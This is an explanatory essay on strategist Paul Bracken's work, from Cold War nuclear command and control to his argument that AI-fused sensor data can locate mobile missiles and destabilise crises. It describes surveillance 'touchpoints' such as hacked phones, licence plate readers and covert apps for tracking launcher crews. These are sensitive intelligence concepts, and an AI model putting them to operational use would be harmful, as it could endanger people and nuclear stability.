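# Paul Bracken on AI, big data and the survivability of nuclear forces

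## From Cold War command systems to the second nuclear age, 1977 to 2012

Paul Bracken, an American emeritus professor of management and political science at Yale University, has written about nuclear strategy since the 1970s. His first well-known book, *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), was about the radars, headquarters and chains of authority with which the United States and the Soviet Union would have run a nuclear war. His more recent work is about missiles carried on trucks. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) argues that drones, satellites and hacked phones, with AI to sort the data they collect, are making it possible to find these missiles. If he is right, the states that depend on them can no longer be sure that any would survive a first strike, and crises between nuclear states become more dangerous.

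### Why states hide their missiles

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb an enemy's first strike and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, argues that this capability is harder to get than much of the writing on nuclear strategy assumes, because surviving warheads are useless to a government that cannot get an order to them. A state with a fragile command system is therefore under pressure to use its weapons early in a crisis, while it still can.

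Strategists call an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces counterforce, or conventional counterforce if it uses non-nuclear weapons. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Effective counterforce weakens crisis stability because the stronger side sees a chance to disarm the weaker, and the weaker side sees that it may have to fire its missiles or lose them.

Thick concrete once protected missiles from attack. By January 1985, The New York Review of Books reported, American and Soviet missiles could land within about 600 feet of their aim points, so each side could probably destroy anything near the earth's surface whose location it knew, including hardened silos. That left concealment as the way to protect missiles. States can hide them in submarines or, on land, move them around on vehicles called transporter erector launchers (TELs). According to Bracken,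 nearly every nuclear state except the United States has come to prefer these mobile land-based missiles since the 1990s.

If a hypothetical state has twenty mobile missiles and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding and destroying each one independently, ten survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about one in a million. If the attacker's chance rises to 90 percent, two survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 12 percent. Attacking would still be a bad risk for a state whose cities could be hit in return. But if the missiles share a radio network or a headquarters, their losses may not be independent, and the chance of losing them all can be much higher.

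### Hudson and Yale

Bracken trained as an engineer at Columbia and took a doctorate at Yale in operations research, the mathematical study of how large organisations can best use their resources, according to SLDinfo's *Dr. Paul Bracken* (2026). Before joining the Yale faculty, he spent ten years at the Hudson Institute, where, according to Carnegie Council's *Paul Bracken*, he led the management consulting division. Herman Kahn, a former RAND Corporation analyst who had become known for *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), founded Hudson. Kahn insisted on analysing how a nuclear war might begin and how governments might limit it, although many people thought the subject too horrible to reason about.

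At Hudson, Bracken worked on a 1977 study of the protection of nuclear weapons against theft and sabotage. In *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, Bracken (2019) describes an earlier case of poor weapons security, based on his conversations with Robert McNamara and Adam Yarmolinsky, later his colleague as a senior fellow at Hudson (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications). In 1961 the US military assured McNamara, the new defence secretary, that the country's nuclear forces were safe and secure. McNamara sent Yarmolinsky, then his assistant, to check. Yarmolinsky found widespread violations of the rule that nobody handles a weapon alone, poor use of the locks on warheads, and live tactical weapons moving about close to the Warsaw Pact border. Bracken concludes that the more complex the organisation, the wider the gap between what people at headquarters believe and what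 happens in the field.

Bracken looks at nuclear war as a management professor, and Yale gave him a joint post in its business school and political science department. NPEC, a Washington nonproliferation group with Bracken on its advisory board, says he was a visiting scholar at the CIA and consulted for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's office for long-range comparisons of military power. He therefore had unusual access, but some of what he reports comes from private conversations that nobody else can check.

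### The 1983 book

The central idea of *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* is tight coupling, which means that a disturbance in one part of a system spreads quickly to the others. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, an essay he adapted from the book, Bracken calls the move from loose to tight coupling the greatest single change in nuclear forces in twenty-five years. An ordinary army survives because it is loosely coupled and can sacrifice a regiment and fight on. A nuclear force cannot treat its parts as expendable, because one enemy submarine close to the coast could destroy much of the bomber fleet or kill the national leadership. The force therefore monitors every small threat centrally, relies on immediate warning, and prepares its reactions in advance.

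Two false alarms showed how a warning could raise the alert level of US nuclear forces. In 1979 an operator's mistake sent a message that the United States was under nuclear attack. Ten fighters took off from three bases, and missile and submarine bases across the country went on higher alert. In 1980 a 46-cent computer chip failed and produced a similar message. Crews readied about a hundred B-52 bombers for takeoff, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post left its base in Hawaii.

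Officials replied that nothing had happened and that the checks had worked. Bracken partly agreed. He thought a single failure was less likely to cause a war than it had been 25 years earlier, because the system was so redundant, and he noted that commanders had dealt safely with about 1,500 false alarms between 1979 and 1982. He worried more about several errors happening at once during a crisis. His example is the night of 5 November 1956, when Britain and France were attacking Egypt and the Soviet Union was threatening them both. American headquarters received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise.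 But General Andrew Goodpaster at the White House reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which then meant all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

Chotard (1984) reads the book the same way in *Bracken, Paul. The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, a review in a Canadian journal of international relations. On this reading, a political crisis with minor origins is a greater danger than false alarms.

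Bracken's second claim is that alerts reinforce each other. Each superpower's sensors monitored the other's forces, and even the other's sensors, so each side saw the other's precautions as threats. In April 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed the aircraft. Soviet reconnaissance apparently noticed, and the submarines went back to their usual stations. In that incident each side was reacting to one move at a time. A general alert would involve dozens of such moves, and Bracken feared a ratchet like the mobilisations of 1914, in which every army did what its plans required and no government could work out how to de-escalate.

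The third claim, that authority loosens as the alert level rises, involves two mechanisms. First, safeguards that slow everything down in peacetime come off as forces prepare to fight, which Bracken says is what going on alert means. Second, according to The New York Review of Books' account of the book, a president could delegate launch authority in advance, so that it passed to the highest surviving link in the chain of command whenever the links above fell silent. An enemy could then gain nothing by killing the president. The reviewer calls such a system "fail deadly". It would also be very hard to switch off, because Moscow might have had to negotiate a ceasefire with five separate American commands.

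Bracken's emphasis was different in 2019, when he wrote that delegation in advance was meant to preserve unity of command and prevent scattered "islands" of launch authority from forming wherever a radio still worked. The two accounts are compatible if the later one describes the intention and the earlier one the likely result under attack, but outsiders could not settle this because the actual instructions were secret. Bracken also said in 2019 only that it "seems likely" that launch authority itself moves with the alert level, so the part of the claim about removing checks is firmer.

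Critics have challenged Bracken's comparison with 1914. The Harvard scholar Joseph Nye used to say that Europe's leaders would have stayed out of the war if a crystal ball had shown them its outcome, and that nuclear weapons provide such a crystal ball. Bracken's book contains a fair answer. Foreseeing the outcome restrains leaders from choosing war, but it does much less to stop a series of precautions that each look sensible when taken. The lack of evidence for his argument is a harder problem. By Bracken's own account, the American system went into high gear only once, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that crisis ended peacefully. He rightly points out that the quiet years before 1914 also reassured people, but quiet years would look the same if he were wrong about the danger.

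Even so, Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, a much later survey of the field, says the book dealt credibly with many of the most fundamental issues. Bracken has also kept to the book's argument. In *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, Bracken (2020) warns that attacking a nuclear enemy's communications raises the risk of uncontrolled escalation.

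### Keeping humans in charge of launch

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The agreement is not binding. It also seems to address a danger that Bracken had already set aside in his 1983 book. Officials at the time assured the public that a human was always in the decision loop, and Bracken accepted this but still thought the system dangerous. Had the 1980 alarm lasted a little longer, the president would in a sense have been in charge, but aides would have woken him to say that he had fourteen minutes to leave the White House and choose a plan of retaliation. The book predates the pledge by four decades, so applying its argument to the pledge is an inference.

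In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan (2025), an American lieutenant general, welcomes the pledge and considers launch by machine relatively easy to prohibit. He is concerned about AI in the systems that shape what a leader is told, including intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and decision aids. The leader may not know that AI influenced the information. People under stress tend to trust machines too much, and an error in one model can pass to the next. Shanahan wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments behind nuclear options. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he quotes the head of US Strategic Command promising to use it to "enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority.

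Bracken's view of automated launch comes from war games. Launch on warning means firing when sensors report an attack, before anything has landed. In the many games he played at Hudson and for the Pentagon, it was one of the first options players rejected. They did so at once in Proud Prophet, a 1983 game of a US–Soviet war in Europe in which the secretary of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff took part. Bracken infers that nobody sane would switch on an autonomous nuclear weapon. He adds that other countries may not share this principle, and that the United States is drifting towards automatic responses in cyberwar. His inference is a little weak because, by his own account, launch on warning remained among the secret options available to real leaders.

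### The second nuclear age

After the Cold War, Bracken turned to Asia. In *Fire in the East* (1999), he argued that missiles and weapons of mass destruction were spreading across the continent, from Israel to North Korea, and were ending the long period in which Western forces could operate there from safe bases. The book's subtitle included the phrase "second nuclear age", which the strategist Colin Gray also used that year as the title of his book *The Second Nuclear Age*.

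Bracken (2012) took the phrase as the title of his book *The Second Nuclear Age* and developed the thesis. He argued that two disciplined blocs had given way to many nuclear states of unequal strength, each with its own quarrels. The newer ones may have more vulnerable forces and weaker conventional armies than the superpowers had, and less time to learn restraint. By 2019 he counted nine nuclear-armed states and at least eighteen countries with some part in nuclear command and control, including those that host American bombs or help with warning and missile defence.

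Having more players also allows moves that have no equivalent in a contest between two sides. One of Bracken's examples dates from 1972, when Henry Kissinger went to Beijing with Richard Nixon and gave the Chinese details of the Soviet nuclear forces in the Far East. These included weapon types, yields, ranges and exact locations, with maps and photographs, none of which the Chinese could have assembled for themselves. The information immediately improved China's position against the Soviet Union without any new weapons.

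The other main thesis is that states constantly use nuclear weapons without firing them, to restrain a rival, make up for a weak army, or bargain. Shaw, in *Rethinking the Utility of Nuclear Weapons*, a review by a former US arms control official, found this the weakest part. He complained that Bracken conflates the bomb's physical effects with political effects that depend on how people perceive it, and never specifies how the weapons produce the political ones. Other means might work as well. The 1978 submarine episode in Bracken's earlier work offers a partial reply. By moving bombers, Washington showed Moscow that it had noticed the submarines, and they left. The episode shows a visible mechanism, but it doesn't show that the bombers had to be nuclear or that the same move would work for Pakistan.

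Shaw also remarked that, by Bracken's own admission, the second nuclear age is neither second nor an age, since it overlaps with the Cold War. This seems a minor fault in the label. Shaw's more serious criticism is that Bracken, in ranking some cases of proliferation as worse than others, gives too little weight to the chance that one new nuclear state will prompt several others to follow.

The reviewers disagree about what Bracken called "nonsense". Shaw says it was the risk of accidental nuclear war. Major David Leaumont, in *The Second Nuclear Age*, a review for the US Air Force's Air University, says it was the claim that nuclear weapons sit on "hair-trigger" alert. Leaumont agrees with Bracken but complains that he gives too little evidence. Leaumont's version fits better with the rest of Bracken's work. Bracken had argued since 1983 that a lone accident was unlikely to start a war,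 but he never stopped worrying about accidents in a crisis, and he objects to launch on warning because it makes them more likely.

Bracken proposed that the United States promise never to use nuclear weapons first and guarantee a nuclear response against any country that did. The physicist Joe Levinger, a Quaker and veteran of the wartime Metallurgical Laboratory, liked the no-first-use pledge but rejected the guaranteed response. In *The Second Nuclear Age*, written for the American Physical Society, he also observed that neither he nor Bracken had many specific policies to offer. This is a fair criticism of Bracken's book, in which Bracken mainly recommends thinking harder.

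### Scenarios and war games

Bracken learned how to think harder largely from Kahn. William Schneider, who joined Hudson in 1968, described Kahn's method in Hudson Institute's *The Centenary of Herman Kahn*. On the day Soviet-led troops entered Czechoslovakia, Kahn called together the whole staff and outside consultants to argue about how the crisis connected with Vietnam and the Middle East. He wanted people who could draw on their expertise without being confined by it. One early colleague was a former railroad fireman whom intelligence officers sought out at the start of the Korean War because of his thesis on the Trans-Siberian railway.

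Bracken's version relies on games. SLDinfo credits him with leading Proud Prophet, while the online encyclopedia entry *Paul Bracken* describes him only as its chronicler. He uses such exercises to find issues that other methods miss, such as how quickly senior officials discard an option that looked excellent on paper, rather than to predict what a country will do. He thinks studying only the likely cases is bad analysis, because nobody knows the likelihoods and the record of guessing them is poor.

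*Managing Strategic Surprise* (2008), which Bracken edited with Ian Bremmer and David Gordon, approached the same difficulty from the business side. It brought together risk management specialists and national security analysts, on the view that governments had neglected methods banks and companies had developed to prepare for shocks. Bracken was still pressing the idea in 2019, when he suggested that states stress-test their nuclear command systems, as regulators had done with banks since the 2008 financial crisis.

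A scenario can show that a path to disaster exists, and a government may be wise to block it, but the scenario does not show how probable that path is. Bracken acknowledges this in the 2020 report, where he says he cannot predict the future. Yet in the same report he forecasts rapid progress in tracking mobile missiles, and the accuracy of that forecast depends on how well the sensors work.

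## The argument that mobile missiles can be found, 2016 to 2020

Bracken first set out that forecast in *The Cyber Threat to Nuclear Stability*, published in the journal *Orbis* in spring 2016. His main argument was that the tools of cyberwar were spilling over into precision strike and nuclear missions. He singled out big data analytics, which extracts information from data sets too large for ordinary statistical software, and computer vision, which recognises objects in images. Strategists had usually left both out of their assessments. Bracken argued that these technologies, combined with drones and accurate weapons, were making the hunt for mobile missiles "faster, cheaper, and better", a phrase he was still using in 2020.

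Bracken used "cyber" broadly, to include an intelligence service tapping ordinary phones, security cameras and licence plate readers and linking them through data analytics. In *The Intersection of Cyber and Nuclear War* (The Strategy Bridge, 2017), he dismissed the idea of hacking a missile's control system as "magic dust". Without data analytics, he wrote in *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016), an essay that accompanied the *Orbis* article, those hunting the missiles would be like a Cold War navy searching the ocean for submarines, making some lucky finds but too few to risk a first strike.

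### Why states put their missiles on trucks

The 2020 report begins with the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq fired 42 Scud missiles at Israel from truck-mounted launchers. American laser-guided bombs and cruise missiles destroyed nearly all of Iraq's fixed targets, but according to Bracken neither the United States nor Israel could find the launchers before they fired. Other governments learned that mobile missiles were harder to destroy than fixed ones. Satellite navigation soon made fixed targets even easier for the United States to hit. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian engineers sold their knowledge of launchers abroad, and China bought used launchers from the Soviet SS-20 missile force.

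Missiles also suited governments that would have struggled to run an air force, which needs pilots, mechanics, spare parts and several layers of commanders. Bracken gives the example of Egypt in 1967, when Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force on the ground in a few hours. President Nasser thought his planes were attacking Israel as ordered, and did not learn of their destruction for two days.

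Bracken describes the contest between hiding and finding with a model from the 1960s called max-min theory. Its two main variables are accuracy, or how close a weapon lands to its target, and search, or how long it takes to find the target. The hiding state builds its force first. Its rival looks at that force and then divides its money between better weapons and better search. The hiding state should therefore choose the force that leaves it the most surviving weapons after the rival's best response. Bracken complains that the standard Cold War models of nuclear stability had no term for search. He uses max-min theory to frame the problem and puts no numbers into it.

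By the 1990s, weapons had become much more accurate, but the ability to find moving targets had barely improved. A conventional warhead guided to within one to five metres can destroy a truck if the attacker knows where it is. States that deployed mobile missiles were betting that attackers would not be able to find them.

Bracken argues that mobile missiles have become more vulnerable, though he does not say by how much. He reasons that they have had serious problems since the Cold War that nobody has solved, and that new search technologies exploit those problems, especially when AI combines their results. His argument does not assume a breakthrough, such as a radar that can see into tunnels, although he thinks one is possible.

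### The old weaknesses

Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) already had a section on the problems of mobile systems. Most of these problems arise because a moving missile depends on a lot of outside support. A silo crew waits for one order, which can arrive over a buried cable, but a mobile crew also needs to know when to leave, which route to take, where to stop and what to aim at, since the range to each target changes with the missile's position.

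Large launchers can use only some routes, because some roads and bridges cannot bear their weight and some overpasses are too low. Off the road, a launcher may bog down where satellites can see it. When the United States moved nuclear missiles around Europe in the Cold War, planners scouted the routes in advance and told drivers exactly where to turn, because road signs might be out of date or enemy agents might have switched them. Bracken thinks "portable" would describe the largest missiles better than "mobile". Because of these limits, missiles in Pakistan or North Korea have less room to hide than each country's total area suggests, though Bracken does not estimate how much of that area is usable.

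Headquarters has to direct all this by radio, and every mishap adds to the traffic. If a support truck slides into a ditch, someone has to report it, ask for a wrecker and request a new route. Practice would reduce the confusion, but exercises with mobile forces are expensive, and Bracken expects governments to skimp on them. North Korea had about five million mobile phones in 2019, and he also doubts that every young conscript will obey an order to switch off his phone.

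To guard against theft, mutiny or accidental launch, the newer nuclear states store warheads apart from missiles in peacetime and usually assign them to elite guards with their own chain of command. Before a launch, the guards and missile crews have to meet and fit the warheads to the missiles, which means more vehicles to spot and more messages to intercept.

Once found, a launcher is easy to destroy. Its covers keep out rain and dust, but a rifle bullet will go through them. A cluster bomb scatters between 200 and 500 bomblets, and shrapnel from a single bomblet can cover a circle 350 feet in radius. Cold War studies found that even very heavy trucks overturn at a blast pressure of four to five pounds per square inch, which a nuclear explosion produces over a wide area. An attacker therefore needs only an approximate position.

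Insiders are another danger. The drivers and convoy guards are often low-ranking and badly supervised, and a short-staffed unit may take anyone with the right skills. An infiltrator could report a convoy's position or bring in malware on a flash drive. Headquarters might be slow to learn that anything was wrong. The 1977 Hudson study that Bracken worked on found that the more serious an accident with nuclear weapons was, the less likely officers were to report it to their superiors.

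The last major weakness is that going on alert is conspicuous. Mobile missiles are stored in a few known places in peacetime, so they have to disperse to be safe, whereas missiles in silos or in submarines at sea are always ready. To disperse them, a country has to recall crews, close roads and send out convoys that bystanders will film. Bracken thinks the sight of this could itself provoke an attack.

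Bracken says that problems like these led the United States not to rely on land-based mobile missiles for deterrence. But by his own account, the plan to shuttle the MX missile around Utah in a shell game failed because of its cost and local political resistance. The United States also fielded mobile missiles in Europe in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union built the SS-20, so governments that knew the drawbacks well sometimes accepted them anyway.

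### Touchpoints

Bracken borrows the term "touchpoint" from marketing to show how a hunter could exploit these weaknesses. In marketing, a touchpoint is any contact between a customer and a company, such as a visit to a shop, an advertisement or an app. In his version, the customer is the missile and the company is a foreign intelligence service. Contact with a fuel truck, a technician's phone or the warhead guards' radio also counts if these are usually close to the missile. National Defense University's *Spotlight Webinar* (2020) describes a seminar in May 2020 at which Bracken presented such frameworks as common in business schools and virtually unknown in strategic studies.

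The report's diagram has twenty touchpoints, of which four existed in the Cold War. Elsewhere Bracken says he quickly found at least 25. The older system relied mainly on satellite pictures and intercepted messages. The newer touchpoints include hacked security cameras, hacked phones, drone video, facial recognition, licence plate readers and microphones that recognise an engine by its vibration, a method already used against drug smugglers' boats. Bracken calls the Cold War effort "low touch", meaning occasional and slow, and the new one "high touch", meaning frequent and unobtrusive. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* disputes his description of the Cold War effort. Its abstract says the United States had substantial success in tracking submarines and mobile missiles even then.

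Some of the touchpoints are mundane. A launcher's engine lubrication schedule, copied from a hacked computer, shows how far the launcher has been driving and so how often its crew practises. A fast-food chain near a headquarters could offer a discount to "those who protect our nation" through an app that secretly reports to a foreign intelligence service whenever the phone passes a small radio beacon. Licence plate readers could detect the private cars of missile crews hurrying to base, hours before any launcher moves. Cameras and phone data could confirm that the crews had been recalled, and the hunter could send drones to the right district in time to see the convoy leave.

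The count of twenty slightly overstates the hunter's advantage. Several items, including facial recognition and plate reading, may rely on the same cameras, and others, such as the analysis of location data, process information rather than collect it. Combining sources helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five sources has a 30 percent chance of catching a launcher on a given day. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83 percent. If all five depend on the mobile phone network and the government turns it off, the chance is zero. Bracken mentions such shutdowns in Kashmir, but replies that switching everything off would also cripple the government's own communications and that intelligence services know ways around most blocks. His best examples combine sources that fail for different reasons, such as a drone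 camera and a phone signal.

### From sensor to weapon

A sighting is useful only once it reaches someone who can act on it. Bracken uses the term "information chains" for the communication links that carry touchpoint data to the analysts. Edge computing shortens these chains by doing some of the analysis in the sensor. A small drone that can recognise a launcher with its onboard computer can send a brief message instead of sending hours of video to a distant server. The brief message is faster to send and harder for the missile crew to detect.

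The links form part of what business schools call a value chain, the full set of coordinated activities by which an organisation does a job. Bracken divides the hunt into five main activities: collecting data, fusing it into one picture, assessing what the picture means, distributing the result to commanders and weapons, and then operating. Operating may mean a strike, but also moving forces closer or warning the other side. Bracken prefers "value chain" to the military's "kill chain" because it leaves room for these political choices.

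Much of AI's role is in collection and fusion. It can pick out the long, narrow shape of a launcher in drone video, match a face or a number plate to a list, and learn a force's routine movements so that unusual ones stand out. If a camera detects a possible match, the system can also turn other cameras towards the streets ahead or send a drone to check. Bracken suggests that software might eventually predict a missile's next two locations. He thinks AI could take over some of the assessment as well, but wants senior political leaders to stay involved. His precedent is President Eisenhower, who insisted on approving each U-2 spy flight over the Soviet Union.

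Bracken argues that to find mobile missiles reliably, a country has to build the whole chain and study its target for years. If it merely buys drones and satellites and puts them together, it may find an occasional missile, but he writes that these will be "lucky cases". He sees strong signs that the major powers are doing the longer work, but he says their plans are highly secret, which makes the signs hard to check.

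### What a shorter delay is worth

Latency is the delay between an event and the moment a report of it reaches people who can act on it. During the Cuban missile crisis, aerial photographs were 24 to 48 hours old when leaders saw them. Bracken estimates that Cold War systems took roughly a hundred times as long as today's to collect and process such information.

Bracken does not work out what this means for a search, so the following example is not his. Suppose a launcher averages 10 kilometres an hour and a report of its position is 24 hours old. The launcher could be anywhere within 240 kilometres of that position, an area of about 181,000 square kilometres, or one and a half times the size of North Korea. If the delay is a hundred times shorter, a little over 14 minutes, the radius is 2.4 kilometres and the area is about 18 square kilometres. The area is 10,000 times smaller because it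 depends on the square of the delay.

Roads and terrain change these figures. On a single road without junctions, the launcher could be anywhere along a 480-kilometre stretch after a day, or a 4.8-kilometre stretch after 14 minutes, so the stretch to search is only a hundred times shorter. A real road network falls between the two cases, and rivers and mountains further limit where the launcher could be.

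Fast sensors also help less if the decision to fire is slow. Bracken's example is the American use of cruise missiles in Afghanistan, where it once took 24 to 48 hours to hit a target after finding it, largely because officials in Washington had to review the danger to civilians. Streamlined reviews cut the time between locating a target and firing to an hour or less. Bracken rightly calls this a great improvement, but after an hour, a launcher moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 314 square kilometres. The attacker would have to keep track of the launcher until the weapon arrived.

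The calculation also assumes that the launcher was detected. If it left its base unnoticed and every later sensor missed it, faster reporting would make no difference. A forecast of missile survival needs the chance of detection as well as the delay, and Bracken's report gives no measured detection rates.

### How far the business examples reach

He instead offers management frameworks, which he says "do not predict what is going to happen", along with histories, press reports, technical books and examples from commerce. In 2019, for instance, he visited the headquarters of the snack company Frito-Lay to discuss robots that scan supermarket shelves and reorder stock. Such cases are good evidence that a technology exists and is getting cheaper, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform against soldiers who are trying to hide.

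Drawing on National Security Agency reports to Congress, Bracken says that a modern intelligence service can easily process 500 million records of calls, emails and texts to target some 50 suspected terrorists. He asks the reader to imagine that the 50 are missile crew or warhead guards. He guesses that a missile programme like North Korea's or Pakistan's might involve 20,000 people, a number today's databases can easily handle. The 500 million figure shows that the computing capacity exists. But the American government can compel American phone companies to hand over their records, while a country looking for North Korea's missiles would have to steal North Korean records. The figure also does not show how often the agency knew where any of the 50 suspects were.

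Bracken's favourite comparison for the hunt for mobile missiles is car insurance. In the 2016 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he described sensors that insurers attach to cars to record speed, braking and left turns. The insurer estimates how likely each driver is to crash and how much the crash would cost. A hunter could likewise rate each missile by the probability of finding it in a given spot and by its importance, meaning its payload and how quickly it can move. By 2020 the sensor had become software on the driver's phone, and Bracken suggested that hesitant left turns and hard braking would reveal an inexperienced launcher crew.

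Bracken returned to the comparison in September 2026 in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, writing that insurers' phone apps build up a "behavioral life pattern" of each customer (Bracken 2026). The apps can detect whether a parent or a teenager is driving and how the driving changes after an hour in a pub. He calls this highly suggestive of what the American and Chinese militaries are now doing with mobile targets, in which he includes missiles, aircraft carriers, satellites and submarines.

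The comparison with car insurance explains well how scraps of mundane data can identify a vehicle and its driver. But drivers cooperate by installing the insurer's app in return for a discount, while a missile crew has every reason to leave its phones behind. Mistakes are also more serious for an attacker, who may lose a city by missing one nuclear missile in twenty, whereas an insurer can misjudge one driver in twenty and still make a good profit.

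Data is also scarce. Insurers can check their predictions against a steady supply of real accidents, but by Bracken's account no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile nuclear missiles. A hunter's software would therefore have to learn from exercises, and he expects poorer nuclear states to hold few of them. He says lack of practice would make a real dispersal clumsier and noisier, but it would also leave the hunter with little idea of what one looks like.

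## What findable missiles would do to crises and arms races

No country has ever fully dispersed its missiles, so nobody knows how governments would behave if one did. Bracken thinks ordering a full dispersal would be the most provocative decision a leader ever made, and he complains that governments and scholars have hardly studied it. The closest Cold War parallel he finds is an emergency launch of the American bomber force to save it from attack, which never happened either.

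### Moving the missiles

In a hypothetical crisis between North Korea and the United States, North Korea's missiles are in a few lightly protected storage sites and American forces are building up nearby. If North Korea's leader leaves the missiles there and the Americans don't attack, nothing changes. If they do attack, he loses his deterrent and is, in Bracken's words, "likely to be a dead bum". If he disperses the missiles, they are harder to destroy, but tension rises, an accidental launch becomes more likely, and Washington may conclude that he is about to fire.

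Dispersal can therefore deter an attack or provoke one, depending largely on how well the other side can track the missiles once they have left storage. Bracken gives no figures for this, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose North Korea has 20 missiles, an American strike on the storage sites would destroy 19 of them, and North Korea would fire any that survived. If Washington thinks there is a 2 percent chance that North Korea will attack with all 20, it can expect an average of 0.4 missiles to be fired if it waits and one if it strikes, so it waits.

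Now the missiles disperse, and Washington raises its estimate to 30 percent. If it waits, it can expect to face six missiles on average. If American sensors are poor and a strike would destroy only four of the 20, Washington would face the other 16, so waiting is still better. If the sensors are good and a strike would destroy 17, it would face only three, so it has a reason to attack. North Korea can work this out too, which gives it a reason to disperse early or to fire before it loses its missiles.

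But a president might not go by the average. If each dispersed missile has a 15 percent chance of surviving the strike, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is about 96 percent. If the president waits, there is a 70 percent chance that North Korea fires nothing. A president who mainly wants to avoid losing even one city would wait. Better tracking makes an attack more tempting, but an attack looks safe only if the tracking is nearly perfect.

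Bracken contrasts this with 1962, when the United States did not know where many Soviet missiles were, especially the intermediate-range ones in Europe. He also warns that a third country might join in, and doubts that either the United States or China would stay out of a war in Korea.

### Dispersal as a signal

A weaker state may want its rival to see the missiles move. It could send out only a handful, or send them without warheads, to show it is willing to risk war. Bracken compares this with American nuclear alerts in the Cold War, such as the one Richard Nixon ordered to warn Moscow and Beijing not to interfere with the bombing of Hanoi. In *The ‘New’ Nuclear Age Is Not New*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Bracken calls such moves a "grammar" of escalation. He concedes that the Vietnam signals did not work particularly well.

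Bracken argues that North Korea might well be crazy enough to disperse its missiles, and that in most crises it may not need to do more. He is answering the common claim that it would never be crazy enough to launch a nuclear weapon. Dispersal would remind everyone that North Korea can hit Japan and South Korea. A small state in trouble could also use a conspicuous alert to frighten a larger power into helping it. Other countries, including some outside the region, might then raise their own alert levels.

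A missile convoy that leaves its base as a signal looks much like one that leaves to start a war. Bracken suggests that data analytics could help tell them apart by showing whether senior commanders are present and how close the warheads are to the missiles.

### Fitting the warheads

A state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles has to decide separately when to send out each, and it can keep them apart even when both are in the field. Bracken believes, though he doesn't say on what basis, that many of the newer nuclear states have rules setting a minimum distance between the two, perhaps half a kilometre or five kilometres, and that commanders can reduce it if war looks likely.

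Crews would probably fit the warheads in the field, with the missiles lying flat. Headquarters would then send the codes to unlock the warheads, and might also issue orders for what to do if crews lost contact with it. A government could go further and adopt "negative control", under which crews fire unless they receive a coded signal at set intervals, say every two hours.

Fitting the warheads is a threshold because missiles cannot carry out a nuclear attack without them. Before the warheads are fitted, the rival has some time to respond and the government keeps firm control of its weapons. But a government that waits to fit them risks losing the missiles before they are ready, and one that keeps launch authority at its headquarters gives the rival a reason to attack there. Fitting warheads early and delegating launch authority guard against a surprise attack but, as in Bracken's 1983 account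 of alerts, make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

Bracken points out that the right sensors can detect all these steps. He mostly treats this as a danger, but it could also calm a crisis. A rival that can see that the warheads are still five kilometres from the missiles has less reason to panic. Better sensors would also have identified the swans over Turkey in 1956.

### Attacking without nuclear weapons

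Attacking a small nuclear arsenal is more thinkable with conventional weapons because they would kill far fewer civilians than a nuclear strike. In Defense.info's *The Relationship between Nuclear Weapons and the New War Machines*, an excerpt from a later article on navies, Bracken writes that conventional weapons linked to modern sensors "can destroy nearly any target", including mobile missiles. This claim is much stronger than his 2020 forecast of rapid progress, and he offers no test results to support it.

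Bracken expects that in an intense crisis North Korea would disperse its launchers, unlock its warheads and perhaps delegate launch authority in advance. He thinks it would do so mainly because it feared a conventional strike, rather than American nuclear weapons. A president considering such a strike would therefore ask, "Am I actually authorizing a conventional start to a nuclear war?" In studies and war games, Bracken has heard two answers that he considers foolish. One is that North Korea would not dare to use nuclear weapons. The other is that AI models predict a strike would destroy 60 percent of its missiles, which would leave eight out of 20.

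Bracken complains that these games usually end with a count of the weapons left after a few salvos, and don't play out the threats each government would make. He thinks a president with no better options might give in to North Korea or be unable to decide, and that either would be a disaster for national security.

### More missiles, decoys and false data

According to Bracken, states will most likely respond to better tracking by building more missiles. If an attacker's chance of destroying each missile rises from 50 to 90 percent, a state that had 20 missiles needs 100 to keep an average of ten survivors, even if its rival adds no weapons. Bracken argues that future arsenals will grow because reconnaissance improves, whereas Cold War arsenals grew mainly in response to each other. He suggests that China's build-up may already be such a response to better tracking.

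This is why Bracken expects low limits on missile numbers to fail early. Under minimum deterrence, a state keeps only as many weapons as it needs to retaliate. A limit of 20 missiles might satisfy a state that expects ten to survive, but not one that expects two. A treaty could limit the sensors instead, but inspectors would struggle to verify compliance. Counting missiles by satellite was difficult but possible during the Cold War, whereas a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show what its software can find.

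A country that can find its enemy's missiles may also want more weapons. Bracken says the United States slowed its nuclear build-up in the 1960s and 1970s partly because it could already destroy every fixed Soviet target many times over and could not find the mobile ones. If it could find them, it would have more targets to build warheads for.

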